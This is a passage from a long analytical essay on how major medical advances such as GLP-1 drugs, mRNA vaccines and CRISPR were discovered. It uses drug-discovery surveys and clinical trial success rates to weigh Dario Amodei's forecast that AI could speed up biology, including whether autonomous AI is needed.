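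Novo's work on GLP-1 depended on the company's money as well as one person's persistence. Knudsen says in Life Science Sweden's *The scientist behind Novo Nordisk's obesity success* that "we invested for 25 years while everyone else laughed at us". Credit for starting the work is also disputed. *Reflections on the discovery GLP-1 as a satiety hormone*, a memoir by a researcher who ran one of the liraglutide trials, says that the executive Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen took the initiative to make long-acting versions. Prizes and interviews tend to focus on one person in a programme, so they are poor evidence of how much that person did.

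### If the most persistent person had stopped

The effect of losing one researcher depends mainly on whether others were close to the same discovery. Holst's group independently found the active form of GLP-1 within months of Mojsov, so the drugs would probably have arrived at about the same time without her.

If Knudsen had given up in 1996, patients with diabetes would still have had similar drugs. Exenatide did not depend on Novo, and *GLP-1 RAs for Treating Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatosis Liver Disease* dates the approval of a weekly version to 2012 and of Lilly's dulaglutide to 2014. Treatment for obesity would likely have been delayed by several years, because Pfizer had left the field and Lilly had declined to pursue obesity. Somebody would eventually have tried higher doses or stronger drugs, since exenatide also caused modest weight loss. A rival's success can also keep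 a project going. The website atelfo describes how Merck was ready to license out the cancer drug pembrolizumab for almost nothing, but changed its mind when a competitor's similar drug did well.

CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine comes close to an experiment on how much Karikó's work on modified mRNA mattered. The vaccine used unmodified mRNA and was only about 48% effective. Each dose contained 12 micrograms, compared with 30 for Pfizer's and 100 for Moderna's. Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg think the low dose was probably the reason for the poor result, and that modified mRNA let the other companies give a large enough dose. However, CureVac ran its trial later, when the virus had changed, which may also have affected the result.

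Other scientists might have found the same solution without Karikó and Weissman, since a London group reported in 2004 that U-rich RNA sets off the immune system. The discovery could also have come somewhat later without delaying the vaccines, because the stabilised coronavirus spike was not ready until about 2017. But Moderna and BioNTech needed years of practice with modified mRNA before 2020. If the discovery had come ten years later, the first mRNA vaccines would probably have been weaker or later, and countries would have relied more on the vaccines that used engineered viruses or purified protein. Those also worked, so the loss would have been serious but partial.

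Salk was easier to replace than either woman. The foundation was paying several other polio researchers, including Sabin, whose oral vaccine came into wide use in the early 1960s. Without the foundation, both vaccines would probably have come later.

### Could one planner have run the relay?

Putting one planner in charge might have sped up parts of this work, as a supporter of agentic AI could argue. An AI scientist that wanted an mRNA vaccine in 1990 might have worked on delivery, inflammation and the viral protein at the same time, without waiting for other people to solve them for their own reasons. This is plausible for delivery, which everyone knew was a problem. It is less plausible for inflammation, which Karikó and Weissman first took for a benefit, and nobody could have planned in 1982 to turn an anglerfish gene into an obesity drug. A planner would have had to discover these problems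 and opportunities along the way, as the groups did. CRISPR gene editing also grew out of research with other aims.

An AI that only answered questions could have shortened some of the delays between one group's work and the next. After 1992, the answer to "Does any known molecule act like GLP-1 but last longer?" was in a published paper, yet Eng had to rent a booth to find a company that wanted the molecule. Pseudouridine had been in the literature since 1951, and a chemist who asked such an AI how the body's own RNA differs from RNA made in a test tube could have learned of it decades before 2005.

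Polio research shows a limit to this. Whether the virus would grow outside nerve tissue was a bounded question, but for twelve years researchers wrongly accepted that it would not. A system trained on the papers of 1940 would probably have repeated the error. Weller found the right answer because he had spare tubes and used them to try the experiment.

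## Laboratory tools and basic discoveries behind many treatments

Enders, Weller and Robbins found a better way to grow poliovirus in the laboratory. This method was not itself a treatment, but Salk's vaccine depended on it. mRNA vaccines similarly depended on Krieg and Melton's method of making RNA. Amodei bases his historical case for AI mainly on discoveries like these.

### Amodei's argument

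Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely. His list includes advanced microscopes, DNA sequencing, optogenetics (switching nerve cells on with light), mRNA vaccines, and CRISPR, which lets researchers edit chosen genes. It also includes a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. He quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said that progress depends on "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order".

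He then gives four reasons to think that more talent would produce more of these discoveries:

1. Very few researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. This suggests that they succeed through skill, not random search.
2. Researchers could often have made them years earlier, but missed a connection or could not get support.
3. Successful projects were often small, or began as afterthoughts, so large budgets do not explain them.
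4. Many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

Amodei concludes that hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast. At that rate, biology would progress as much in five to ten years as it otherwise would in 50 to 100 years with human biologists. He calls this a guess. He is very sceptical of a hundredfold speedup, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and cells and animals take time to grow.

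### CRISPR, from a puzzle to a treatment

CRISPR is his main example of a discovery that came late. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino was studying an unrelated gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when he found a short piece of DNA repeated five times, with a different piece between each repeat and the next. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, recall that reading this region took several months, though a laboratory can now do it in a day.

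According to *The Heroes of CRISPR* (Lander, 2016), Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, Spain, later found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and spent the next decade trying to explain them. When he joined the university's staff, it had hardly any money or laboratory space for him, so he did his research by computer. By 2000 he had found the repeats in 20 microbes. He and others proposed several purposes for them, but all of them turned out to be wrong.

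In August 2003 Mojica searched public databases for DNA that matched the spacers, the stretches of DNA between the repeats. He had tried this before without success, but the databases had since grown. Of some 4,500 spacers, 88 resembled known DNA, and two-thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile DNA connected with the microbe that carried the spacer. One came from a virus that attacks *E. coli*, and the strain carrying that spacer was resistant to the virus. Mojica realised that the microbes were storing pieces of past invaders to recognise them again. Four journals rejected his paper, and an editor at *Nature* told him, wrongly, that the main idea was already known. The paper appeared in February 2005.

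Researchers at the food company Danisco wanted to protect yogurt bacteria from viruses, and in 2007 they confirmed that CRISPR works as a bacterial immune system. They exposed the bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA to their CRISPR sequences as new spacers. Over the next four years, other groups showed that they could design spacers themselves, that the system cuts DNA, and that in some bacteria a single protein, Cas9, does the cutting with the help of two small RNAs. In 2008, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer predicted that people could use the system to edit genes in other organisms.

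In 2012, two teams made purified Cas9 cut DNA at chosen places in a test tube. Virginijus Siksnys led one in Lithuania, and Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna led the other. Feng Zhang, in Boston, had been trying since early 2011 to make Cas9 work in human cells. He reported success in January 2013, alongside a similar paper from George Church's group at Harvard.

Lander's account calls for some caution because he headed the Broad Institute, where Zhang works, and Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR* asks whether he wrote a self-interested history. The possible bias matters mostly for how he divides credit among the later teams. Ishino and colleagues give much the same order of events as he does.

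The FDA first approved a CRISPR treatment, Casgevy for sickle cell disease, on 8 December 2023. Technicians use CRISPR to edit a patient's own cells outside the body (Chamberlain, 2023, *U.S.-First Gene Therapies for Sickle Cell Disease Approved by FDA*). Vertex, the company behind ivacaftor, developed Casgevy with CRISPR Therapeutics.

### Could it have come years earlier?

In 1987, researchers knew only that the CRISPR repeats existed. Once Mojica and others had published the link between the repeats and immunity, someone proposed gene editing within about three years. Amodei oversimplifies the delay when he writes that people had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

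| Period | Main cause of delay | Would better thinking have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to 2003 | Too little known DNA to compare the spacers with | Very little at first, more as the databases grew |
| 2003 to 2005 | Journals rejected the papers | Yes, from editors and reviewers |
| 2005 to 2012 | Experiments to find the parts and show how they worked, with few people interested | Yes, for some of the time |

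Ishino and colleagues think it was hardly possible to predict the function of the repeats in 1987, because researchers had sequenced so little DNA, especially from viruses and other mobile elements. A brilliant biologist, human or artificial, would have had the same problem. Later steps also depended on tools and luck. Charpentier and Jörg Vogel found one of the two small RNAs with a new kind of sequencing machine. Sylvain Moineau's group saw the DNA being cut only because they happened to find bacteria in which the system worked unusually badly.

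Better thinking might therefore have saved several of the 25 years, but probably not most of them. Captopril and mRNA vaccines fit Amodei's claim better, because in both cases a useful finding was published years before anyone applied it.

CRISPR does support his point about small projects. Mojica copied spacers with a word processor and pasted them into a search program. John van der Oost, who first designed artificial spacers, paid for the work with part of a grant for something else. But Mojica's search worked only because many other laboratories had spent years filling the databases, so a small project can still depend on a great deal of money spent by others.

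### Skill, luck and simultaneous discovery

If every research group had the same chance of a major discovery, hardly any would make two. Suppose 10,000 groups make 50 major discoveries in 50 years. Those discoveries form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from the same group. The expected number of pairs from the same group is about 0.12, so even a few groups with more than one discovery are good evidence against equal chances.

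Some scientists have certainly made more than one major discovery. Zhang helped to develop optogenetics before he worked on CRISPR, and both are on Amodei's list. Black found the first useful beta blocker and then led the work on cimetidine, and Fleming discovered lysozyme before penicillin. But Amodei doesn't count how many such scientists there are, and repeated success may have causes besides skill. A first discovery brings money, good students and early news of other people's results. Zhang learned about CRISPR from a talk by a Harvard microbiologist, which someone in Alicante would not have heard. He then spent a scientific meeting in Miami in his hotel room, reading everything published on the subject.

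Lander also points out that many of the people behind CRISPR, including Mojica, Charpentier and Zhang, did their most important work near the start of their careers. Several were under 30, and several worked far from the famous research centres. A funder who backed only scientists who had already made major discoveries would have missed many of them.

CRISPR researchers also repeatedly reached the same results independently. A French defence laboratory comparing plague samples to help trace biological weapons worked out where the spacers came from and published a month after Mojica. A third group published that September. In 2012 Siksnys submitted his paper two months before Charpentier and Doudna did, but the journal *Cell* rejected it within six days and theirs appeared first. Zhang and Church submitted their papers three weeks apart, though Church knew what Zhang was working on. Compactin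 and the active form of GLP-1 were also each found independently by more than one group.

These near-ties suggest that no single discoverer was essential once the necessary data and tools existed. Without Mojica, biologists would probably have learned what CRISPR does in the same year. That weakens the case for needing one exceptionally persistent planner. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's claim that more talent would speed up discovery, because all the groups could have been slow. But ten times as many researchers would make fewer than ten times as many discoveries if they kept pursuing the same ones.

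### Treatments from research with other aims

Amodei also says that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a well-known test of a related idea in 1976. They took ten leading advances in heart and lung medicine and surgery, identified the research articles essential to them, and checked whether the research in each article had a clinical aim at the time. About 40% did not, according to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an article that criticises the study.

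People still argue about this figure, partly because it is used as evidence in the dispute over animal experiments. Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal research, defended the study in 2010 (*In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”*). Grant, Green and Mason (2003) raised a more serious challenge in *Basic research and health*. They analysed the papers behind five advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, classed only 2% to 21% of the research as basic, and called the earlier method "not repeatable, reliable, or valid".

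The estimates of 40% and 2% to 21% may differ partly because of definitions, since research can lack a clinical aim without being basic biology. The two studies also covered different branches of medicine. Both counted articles, so a founding discovery could count no more than a routine follow-up, and neither study can settle whether a few discoveries account for most of the progress.

*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of how many promising basic discoveries led to treatments. It covered 101 articles, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major medical use. By 2003, randomised trials had tested 27 of the technologies and given at least one positive result for 19. Five were in licensed use and only one was in wide use. Twenty years may be too short a time, given that CRISPR took 36 years to go from the discovery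 of the first repeats to an approved therapy. But if medicine mostly follows from discoveries like these, it follows slowly and from only a few of them. Technologies were about ten times as likely to reach human testing when the original article had an author from industry, which suggests that it helps to have someone ready to develop the work further.

### Experiments as the limit

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, replied to the essay within weeks in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024). McCarty agrees that broadly useful tools matter most, but thinks many obstacles are physical rather than computational. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about ten cents, but has not fallen since 2020. Biologists cannot even reliably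 predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, so they have to try it.

McCarty wants researchers to start with faster and cheaper experiments. For example, they could replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in less than half that time. They also need instruments that follow a living cell over time, because most current instruments take a single snapshot. He says none of this "needs" AI, though AI would probably speed it up. He adds that better experiments would supply the data to train better AI.

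He also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory took six months to discover that one of its projects was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film.

Amodei himself names slow experiments and poor data as limits, so the two mostly disagree about how quickly intelligence can get around them. The number of discoveries per year equals the number of successful projects under way divided by the years each one takes. If 20 are under way and each takes 20 years, one discovery arrives per year. To get ten a year, researchers could finish each of the 20 in two years, or run 200 at once at the old pace. If waiting for cells, animals and other people's results kept any project from taking less than ten years, they would need 100 at once.

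Slow experiments don't rule out a tenfold rate if there are enough laboratories and independent problems, but they make it hard to reach that rate within five to ten years. A ten-year project that starts when powerful AI arrives will finish at the very end of the period in Amodei's forecast, and someone will still have to turn the result into a treatment. His forecast therefore requires AI to shorten projects a great deal as well as multiply them. CRISPR gives mixed evidence on this. Zhang submitted his paper about 20 months after hearing the talk, but he was using 24 years of other people's results.

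### Does insight need goals?

The accurate parts of Amodei's history show that good ideas are scarce and very valuable. They provide much less evidence about whether those ideas have to come from a system that pursues goals by itself.

Mojica's decisive step was to ask a bounded question, "What known DNA do these spacers resemble?", which he answered using a search program with no goals of its own. Lander notes that researchers discovered the function of CRISPR and one of its small RNAs by exploring large sets of data without a particular hypothesis. Software could repeat such searches for every unexplained piece of DNA whenever the databases grew, so nobody would have to remember to try again. A good literature tool could also have shown the editor at *Nature* that Mojica's idea was new.

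Other parts of the work did need agency. Mojica spent more than a decade trying to explain unusual DNA repeats in a salt-marsh microbe and changed his approach after several failures, so discovery rates high for planning, even though his goal was never to edit genes. Zhang's work was shorter but also involved replanning. When his first version of Cas9 clumped together in one part of the cell nucleus, he switched to a version from another bacterium. An adviser could have suggested that switch, but a question-answering system seems less likely to have led anyone to study the repeats for ten years.

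Amodei wants AI to do more than advise because he thinks it can truly accelerate biology only by speeding up the whole research process. Some biologists object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more of it or improve it. Amodei replies that they are picturing the wrong kind of AI. His virtual biologist would get the missing data itself, partly by inventing new ways to measure things.

This is a good reason to involve AI in choosing experiments, but a person could ask a system which experiment would best distinguish between two explanations, run it, and return with the result. The case for autonomy is stronger when there are too many projects for people to direct. McCarty counts more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States alone, and very few of them will ever make a discovery that belongs on Amodei's list. AI could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold by directing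 ten times as many projects, which would probably require a lot of autonomy, or by helping existing researchers choose projects that were ten times as likely to succeed. Nobody has shown that AI advice can be that good, and scientists would have to follow it. But if major discoveries come from skill and not random search, as Amodei argues, better choices should help more than additional attempts.

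## What surveys of approved drugs show

Amodei's history of biology and most of the cases described so far rest on famous discoveries, which may not be typical. Several researchers have therefore tried to classify large sets of approved drugs by how they were discovered. The share found by starting from a target was 9% in one survey and 70% in another, and the share found with the help of luck was 6% in one and 24% in another. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what each survey counted.

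All of the surveys either separate small molecules from biologics or leave one of the two out. Small molecules, such as imatinib, are compounds that chemists can usually make in a laboratory. Biologics, such as antibodies, are much larger molecules, mostly proteins, that living cells produce.

### Starting from a target or from an effect

David Swinney and Jason Anthony's 2011 survey covered 259 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008. Seventy-five were first-in-class, meaning the first approved drugs to work in a particular way. Of these, 50 were small molecules and 25 were biologics. Researchers had found 28 of the small molecules by phenotypic screening and 17 by starting from a target. The other five were modified natural substances.

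This surprised the industry, which had concentrated on targets since the 1980s, and Vincent and colleagues credit it with reviving interest in phenotypic screening. The result varied by disease. A table from the survey, included in the Italian lecture slides *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?*, shows that phenotypic screening produced seven drugs for the brain and nervous system, compared with one from target-based discovery, and seven drugs for infections, compared with three. For cancer, target-based discovery led by five drugs to three. A likely reason is that researchers had found good targets through cancer genetics but knew few for diseases of the brain.

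The order also reversed for follower drugs, which work in the same way as an earlier drug. Target-based discovery produced 83 of these and phenotypic screening produced 30. Once one drug has shown that a target matters, other companies can aim at it directly. Across both groups, target-based discovery produced 100 drugs and phenotypic screening 58, even though people cite this survey as evidence for phenotypic screening.

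In a 2014 paper, three Novartis scientists, Jörg Eder, Richard Sedrani and Christian Wiesmann, extended the survey to 2013. They classified 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs as target-based. Researchers had found another 33 without a hypothesis about the target, and two fitted neither group.

Eder and colleagues reached the opposite result partly because they counted biologics as target-based. This is reasonable, since people who make an antibody usually choose beforehand what it should bind to. Applying the same rule to Swinney and Anthony's survey would raise its count of target-based drugs from 17 to 42, compared with 28 found by phenotypic screening.

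The longer period also made a difference. Among small molecules alone, Eder and colleagues found 45 target-based drugs and 32 others. They argue that the tools for target-based discovery matured only between about 1985 and 2000, so many of the resulting drugs reached the market late. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a delay but saw little sign of it in their data. The data from the extra five years support Eder and colleagues' explanation, although their study found no statistically significant trend over the whole period.

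The two surveys also used different definitions of phenotypic screening. Swinney and Anthony included nearly every drug whose discovery did not start from a target. Eder and colleagues counted a drug only if researchers had tested many compounds, mostly chosen at random, for a visible effect. Only eight of the 33 drugs qualified, including a malaria treatment based on artemisinin. The other 25 started from a compound already known to have some effect.

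Swinney and Anthony counted nitisinone under phenotypic screening, but nobody had found it by screening for a treatment. It belongs to a family of chemicals that a company developed as weedkillers in the 1970s. Safety studies and later work on how it acted suggested that it could treat a rare inherited disease in which the body cannot break down the amino acid tyrosine.

Specialists can disagree about how to classify a single drug. Vincent and colleagues treat ivacaftor as a leading success of phenotypic screening, but Eder and colleagues do not include it among the eight drugs they attribute to that method. Ivacaftor can reasonably be classified either as phenotypic or as target-based, because its discoverers had a particular protein in mind but did not specify how the drug should act on it.

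A newer survey, *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022* (Okuyama, 2023), sorts drugs by what they are and what they act on, so it does not settle the matter. Among the drugs it covers, small molecules dominated until 2014. Antibodies then increased sharply, and drugs made of nucleic acids, such as RNA, gained a growing share. Designing a nucleic acid drug normally requires knowing which gene or message it should affect, so this trend probably favours target-based discovery. Surveys limited to small molecules also miss more new drugs than they used to. Of the 238 drugs that the FDA approved from 2021 to 2025, 138 were small molecules.

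### Why one survey found only 9%

The lowest figure for target-based discovery comes from *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023). Sadri reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents, some of them 150 years old, to trace the origin of every approved drug, and found that target-based tests had led to only 9.4% of the small-molecule drugs. *A Knowledge‐Guided Graph Learning Approach Bridging Phenotype‐ and Target‐Based Drug Discovery* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites Sadri's count as 123 of 1,144 drugs, which would be slightly higher, at 10.8%.

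Sadri's figure is low partly because the survey covers many old drugs, and modern target-based tests didn't exist in 1900 or 1950. The share of all drugs ever approved that were found with such tests is therefore a poor measure of how well the method has worked since the 1980s.

Sadri also classified drugs by the test used to find them. A team can have a target in mind without testing compounds on it directly. Black's team, for example, aimed at a histamine receptor but tested its compounds in rats. Cimetidine would therefore count as target-based if classified by the team's hypothesis, but might count as phenotypic if classified by the test.

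Sadri concludes that target-based discovery is inefficient and may have helped make drug research so expensive. None of these surveys can show that, because efficiency depends on failures as well as successes. Swinney and Anthony counted 17 first-in-class drugs from target-based discovery and 28 from phenotypic discovery. If companies had run nine target-based projects for every phenotypic one, a phenotypic project would have been about 15 times as likely to succeed. If companies had run equal numbers of each, it would have been only 1.6 times as likely. Nobody has counted the projects, so the true ratio is unknown.

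Sadri advises using machine learning to help choose and improve molecules by testing for effects close to the one patients need. This practical advice is more convincing than the charge of inefficiency. Scannell and Bosley's model supports it where such tests better predict the result in patients.

### Where the first molecule came from

Knowing whether researchers had a target doesn't help much in judging how much they planned. A target-based project can begin with a robot testing a large library of compounds or with a chemist drawing a molecule on paper. Eder and colleagues recorded these starting points, and the table regroups their 113 drugs by starting point.

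| Starting point | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A compound already known to affect the body, the target or a related target | 43 | 38% |
| A screen of many candidates | 29 | 26% |
| Rational design of a small molecule | 6 | 5% |
| A target-based biologic, found by screening or design | 33 | 29% |
| Other | 2 | 2% |

Known compounds are the largest group of starting points. Only six small molecules began as rational designs, and most of those were modeled on the substance that the target normally works on. Drugs therefore rarely start as molecules invented from first principles, although popular accounts of drug design emphasize this approach.

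A known starting compound makes the first step easier, but the remaining work can still take a long time, as it did for cimetidine. Still, the table suggests that discovery often depends on the bounded question of whether anyone already has a compound with roughly the desired effect.

Vincent and colleagues noted in 2022 that the second uses of well-known drugs such as sildenafil came from unexpected observations in patients. They knew of no approved second use that had come from a planned screen of existing drugs. This is evidence that the available tests missed useful effects, but it doesn't show that a better prediction tool would miss them too.

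### Two decades from idea to approval

Eder and colleagues also found that the median time from the first publication of the idea, target or type of molecule to FDA approval was 22 years. The median was 20 years for target-based drugs and 25 for the others.

These times depend heavily on which event counts as the start. For target-based drugs, Eder and colleagues usually counted from the publication of the finding that made a drug project possible. For imatinib, they counted from 1985, when researchers had identified the fused protein, which gives 16 years to approval. Counting from the discovery of the unusual chromosome in 1960 would give 41 years. For bevacizumab, an antibody that stops tumours from growing blood vessels, they counted from 1983, when researchers purified the protein it blocks, although other researchers had reported in 1945 that tumours could make blood vessels grow.

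The five-year difference does not prove that having a target makes research faster, because the survey leaves out many of the slowest target-based projects. All but four of the 33 drugs found without a target hypothesis began before 1985, so even a project that took 30 years could finish in time for the survey. A target-based project that began in 1990 and took 30 years would have finished in 2020, too late to be included.

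Most of the difference arose late in the process. Target-based drugs took a median of eight years to go from publication of the patent on the final molecule to approval, while the others took 16. Some of that time had little to do with research. For example, the FDA approved the artemisinin-based malaria treatment in 2009, long after doctors in other countries had begun using it.

None of these figures measures how far ahead anyone planned, because they can include work by separate groups and years when nobody pursued that work. The time from patent to approval is probably closer to how long one team pursued a goal, since the company that owns the molecule often runs the trials.

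### How often luck was involved

*Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) estimates that luck contributed to about 24% of marketed drugs. The researchers searched three books and one paper for drugs whose discovery involved serendipity, and found 84 among 1,437 small molecules (5.8%). Of these, 31 came from events in the laboratory, and doctors or patients found new uses for the other 53.

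The 24% includes another 263 drugs that are chemical relatives of the first 84. Penicillin alone adds 21. Without Fleming's mould, chemists might not have made any of these 21, so luck played some part. But chemists developed the relatives deliberately, which makes the 5.8% more useful for measuring planning.

A relative was supposed to treat the same condition as the original drug, but this rule also seems to have been applied loosely. The 20 drugs added as relatives of promethazine, an allergy drug, include the antipsychotic chlorpromazine.

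The list of 84 also has problems, since it includes captopril and imatinib, two famous examples of deliberate design. It classes captopril as a laboratory accident, perhaps because the drug's history began with snake venom. But Squibb tested the venom on purpose, and chemists designed the drug years later.

Imatinib appears among the drugs that turned out to treat a condition other than the intended one, perhaps because it also blocks other kinases and so later proved useful against other cancers. However, the FDA first approved it for the leukaemia its makers had intended it to treat. Eder and colleagues class it as target-based, and Vincent and colleagues call it rationally designed.

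Removing imatinib, captopril and captopril's eight relatives would lower the total only from 24.1% to 23.5%. The larger problem is that other drugs on the list may have equally doubtful stories. One of the books is called *Happy Accidents*, and another is presented as the human stories behind famous drugs. People who write such books have a reason to choose lucky discoveries and exaggerate the role of luck.

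Scientific papers can have the opposite bias. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers may leave an accident out of a paper and describe an orderly investigation instead. They argue that the true share is therefore higher than the one they found.

A simple calculation shows how much these two biases could matter. Let *p* be the true share of drugs that involved luck, *a* the chance that a real accident gets into the books, and *f* the chance that a drug without one gets a lucky story anyway. The share that a survey finds is then

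*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If the books record half of all real accidental discoveries and contain no false ones, a survey result of 5.8% means a true share of 11.6%. If they also wrongly describe 3% of the other drugs as accidental discoveries, the true share is about 6%. If they record every real accidental discovery but still have that 3% error, it is about 3%. Nobody knows how many real cases the books miss or how many false ones they include, so even the 5.8% figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

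### Luck and planning in the same drug

A yes-or-no count also leaves out the order of events. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues, 2025) instead uses four patterns to classify 20 antidepressants, nearly all of which reached patients in the 1980s or later.

| Pattern | What happened | Antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| I | Chance findings only | None |
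| II | A chance finding, then planned work | 1 (moclobemide) |
| III | Planned work, then a chance finding | 1 (esketamine) |
| IV | Planned work only | 18 |

Chemists in Basel first made moclobemide in 1972 while looking for drugs to lower blood fats. It failed at that, but tests in rats showed it blocked monoamine oxidase, the enzyme that iproniazid blocks. Their company then developed it as an antidepressant. Esketamine is one form of ketamine, an anaesthetic that a chemist made in 1962. People who took ketamine recreationally noticed that their depression improved. A small trial supported this in 2000, and the FDA approved esketamine for depression in 2019.

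By these definitions, cisplatin fits pattern II and sildenafil fits pattern III. López-Muñoz and colleagues think that drugs found by chance alone are rare, and that most discoveries in pharmacology combine luck with deliberate work. The histories of penicillin and cisplatin are consistent with this view.

Their result for modern antidepressants depends on how far back one looks. Fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, is in pattern IV. A team formed in 1971 to find a drug that would raise serotonin, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, without the side effects of older antidepressants. The chemists started from diphenhydramine, an allergy drug known to have a related effect, and made 55 variants. They identified fluoxetine in 1972, and the FDA approved it in 1987.

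That was planned work with a clear goal, but the team had that goal because studies of imipramine, an antidepressant from the 1950s, had pointed to serotonin. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues list both imipramine and diphenhydramine as lucky finds. One survey can therefore classify fluoxetine as entirely planned while another classifies the two drugs that led to it as accidents.

Together, the surveys suggest that the first drug of a new kind often comes from luck or broad searching, and later ones from planned work. Most of the newer antidepressants act on the same few signalling chemicals as those of the 1950s, and target-based discovery produced the most follower drugs in Swinney and Anthony's survey. The psychiatrist Donald Klein partly blamed the shortage of new kinds of psychiatric drugs on a loss of serendipity. López-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that researchers now spend less time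 observing patients and rely more on controlled trials. This is plausible, but Klein's argument needs evidence that this change has made chance findings rarer. New kinds of drugs may also be scarce because the brain is hard to study.

López-Muñoz and colleagues chose drugs that ended up as antidepressants, so they could have missed cases where luck led to a different use. For example, atomoxetine, which is not among their 20 drugs, began as an antidepressant but worked better for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. They also acknowledge that they had to rely on the discoverers' own papers and memoirs. *Discovery Origins of All Approved Drugs* (Sadri, 2021), an earlier version of the larger survey's data, also gave priority to discoverers' accounts. Discoverers know best what happened, but they may also want their work to look well planned.

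### Comparing the surveys

| Survey | Drugs covered | How it classified them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony | 75 first-in-class drugs, 1999 to 2008 | By discovery strategy, with biologics separate | 28 phenotypic, 17 target-based |
| Eder and colleagues | 113 first-in-class drugs, 1999 to 2013 | By whether there was a target hypothesis, with biologics included | 78 target-based, 33 not |
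| Sadri | All approved small molecules | By the test that found them | 9.4% target-based |
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | 1,437 small molecules | By stories of luck in four sources | 5.8% lucky, or 24.1% with relatives |
| López-Muñoz and colleagues | 20 newer antidepressants | By the order of luck and planning | 18 with no luck |

The researchers' own positions may have influenced some of these judgements. Eder and his co-authors all worked for Novartis, which had invested in target-based discovery, and they defended that investment, but they also recommended more phenotypic screening. Sadri was a pharmacy student in Tehran when the 2021 data appeared as a supplement to an article urging a "Second Scientific Revolution" in biology. He classified more than a thousand drugs alone and had a strong view of the subject, though this does not make his count wrong.

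For first-in-class drugs, Eder and colleagues' survey is the most useful of the five because it covers a longer period and separates the hypothesis from the starting molecule. It shows that teams commonly had a target by the 2000s and that few started from scratch.

None of the five surveys measures how much planning followed a drug's initial discovery. Penicillin and iproniazid are both on the list of lucky drugs, but penicillin needed far more planning afterwards than iproniazid did. Imatinib would still be classified as a target-based drug if Druker had never phoned the FDA. A survey of planning would have to record how long each team pursued its goal and how often it changed course, and for most drugs nobody has published that history.

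The surveys also count drugs rather than how much each one improved people's health. Docosanol, a cream for cold sores, and imatinib each count as one first-in-class drug. Eder and colleagues' list includes exenatide because it was the first drug of its kind but leaves out liraglutide, so Novo's long programme adds nothing to the total. Vaccines against polio and COVID-19 do not appear in any of the five surveys. If a few treatments provide most of the benefit, we may learn very little about how people found them by studying how they found the typical drug.

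## Trials, manufacture and approval after the discovery

The surveys cover only the work up to finding a promising molecule. Most of these molecules never become medicines, and those that do usually spend longer in trials than in the laboratory.

### Where candidates fail

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. The last two columns follow from those shares.

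| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs entering, out of 100 that start | Drugs entering for each one approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 100 | 15 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 47 | 7 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 13 | 2 |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 7 | 1.1 |

Only 6.7% of the drugs get through all four stages. The FDA's rough figures imply a similar overall success rate, but with more of the failures in phase 3, where they cost the most. In Norstella's figures, the main obstacle is phase 2, which is often the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients.

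These rates have been falling. More than 75% of drugs passed phase 1 in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% did in the latest three-year period. Chancellor (2024), using the same database, compares the current overall rate with a figure of 10.4% published in 2014. Norstella suggests several reasons for the decline. Companies now drop a drug sooner if a biomarker, such as a protein in the blood, shows that it isn't having the intended effect. They have also moved on to harder diseases and abandon drugs that would reach the market behind too many rivals. Dropping a bad drug early saves money, but the phase 3 rate has fallen too, which is harder to see as good news. The exact numbers are uncertain. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of combining the rates for separate phases has biased earlier estimates.

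*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected published figures going back to 1963 and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials had failed throughout. The paper attributes 77% of failures to biological causes, meaning that the drug did not work, was unsafe, or did not behave in the body as hoped. The rest failed for commercial or undisclosed reasons. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and they present the 77% as evidence of the limits of such testing. The figure does show that animal tests let many bad drugs through, but not how many of them another test would have caught.

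### Ten years and a rising bill

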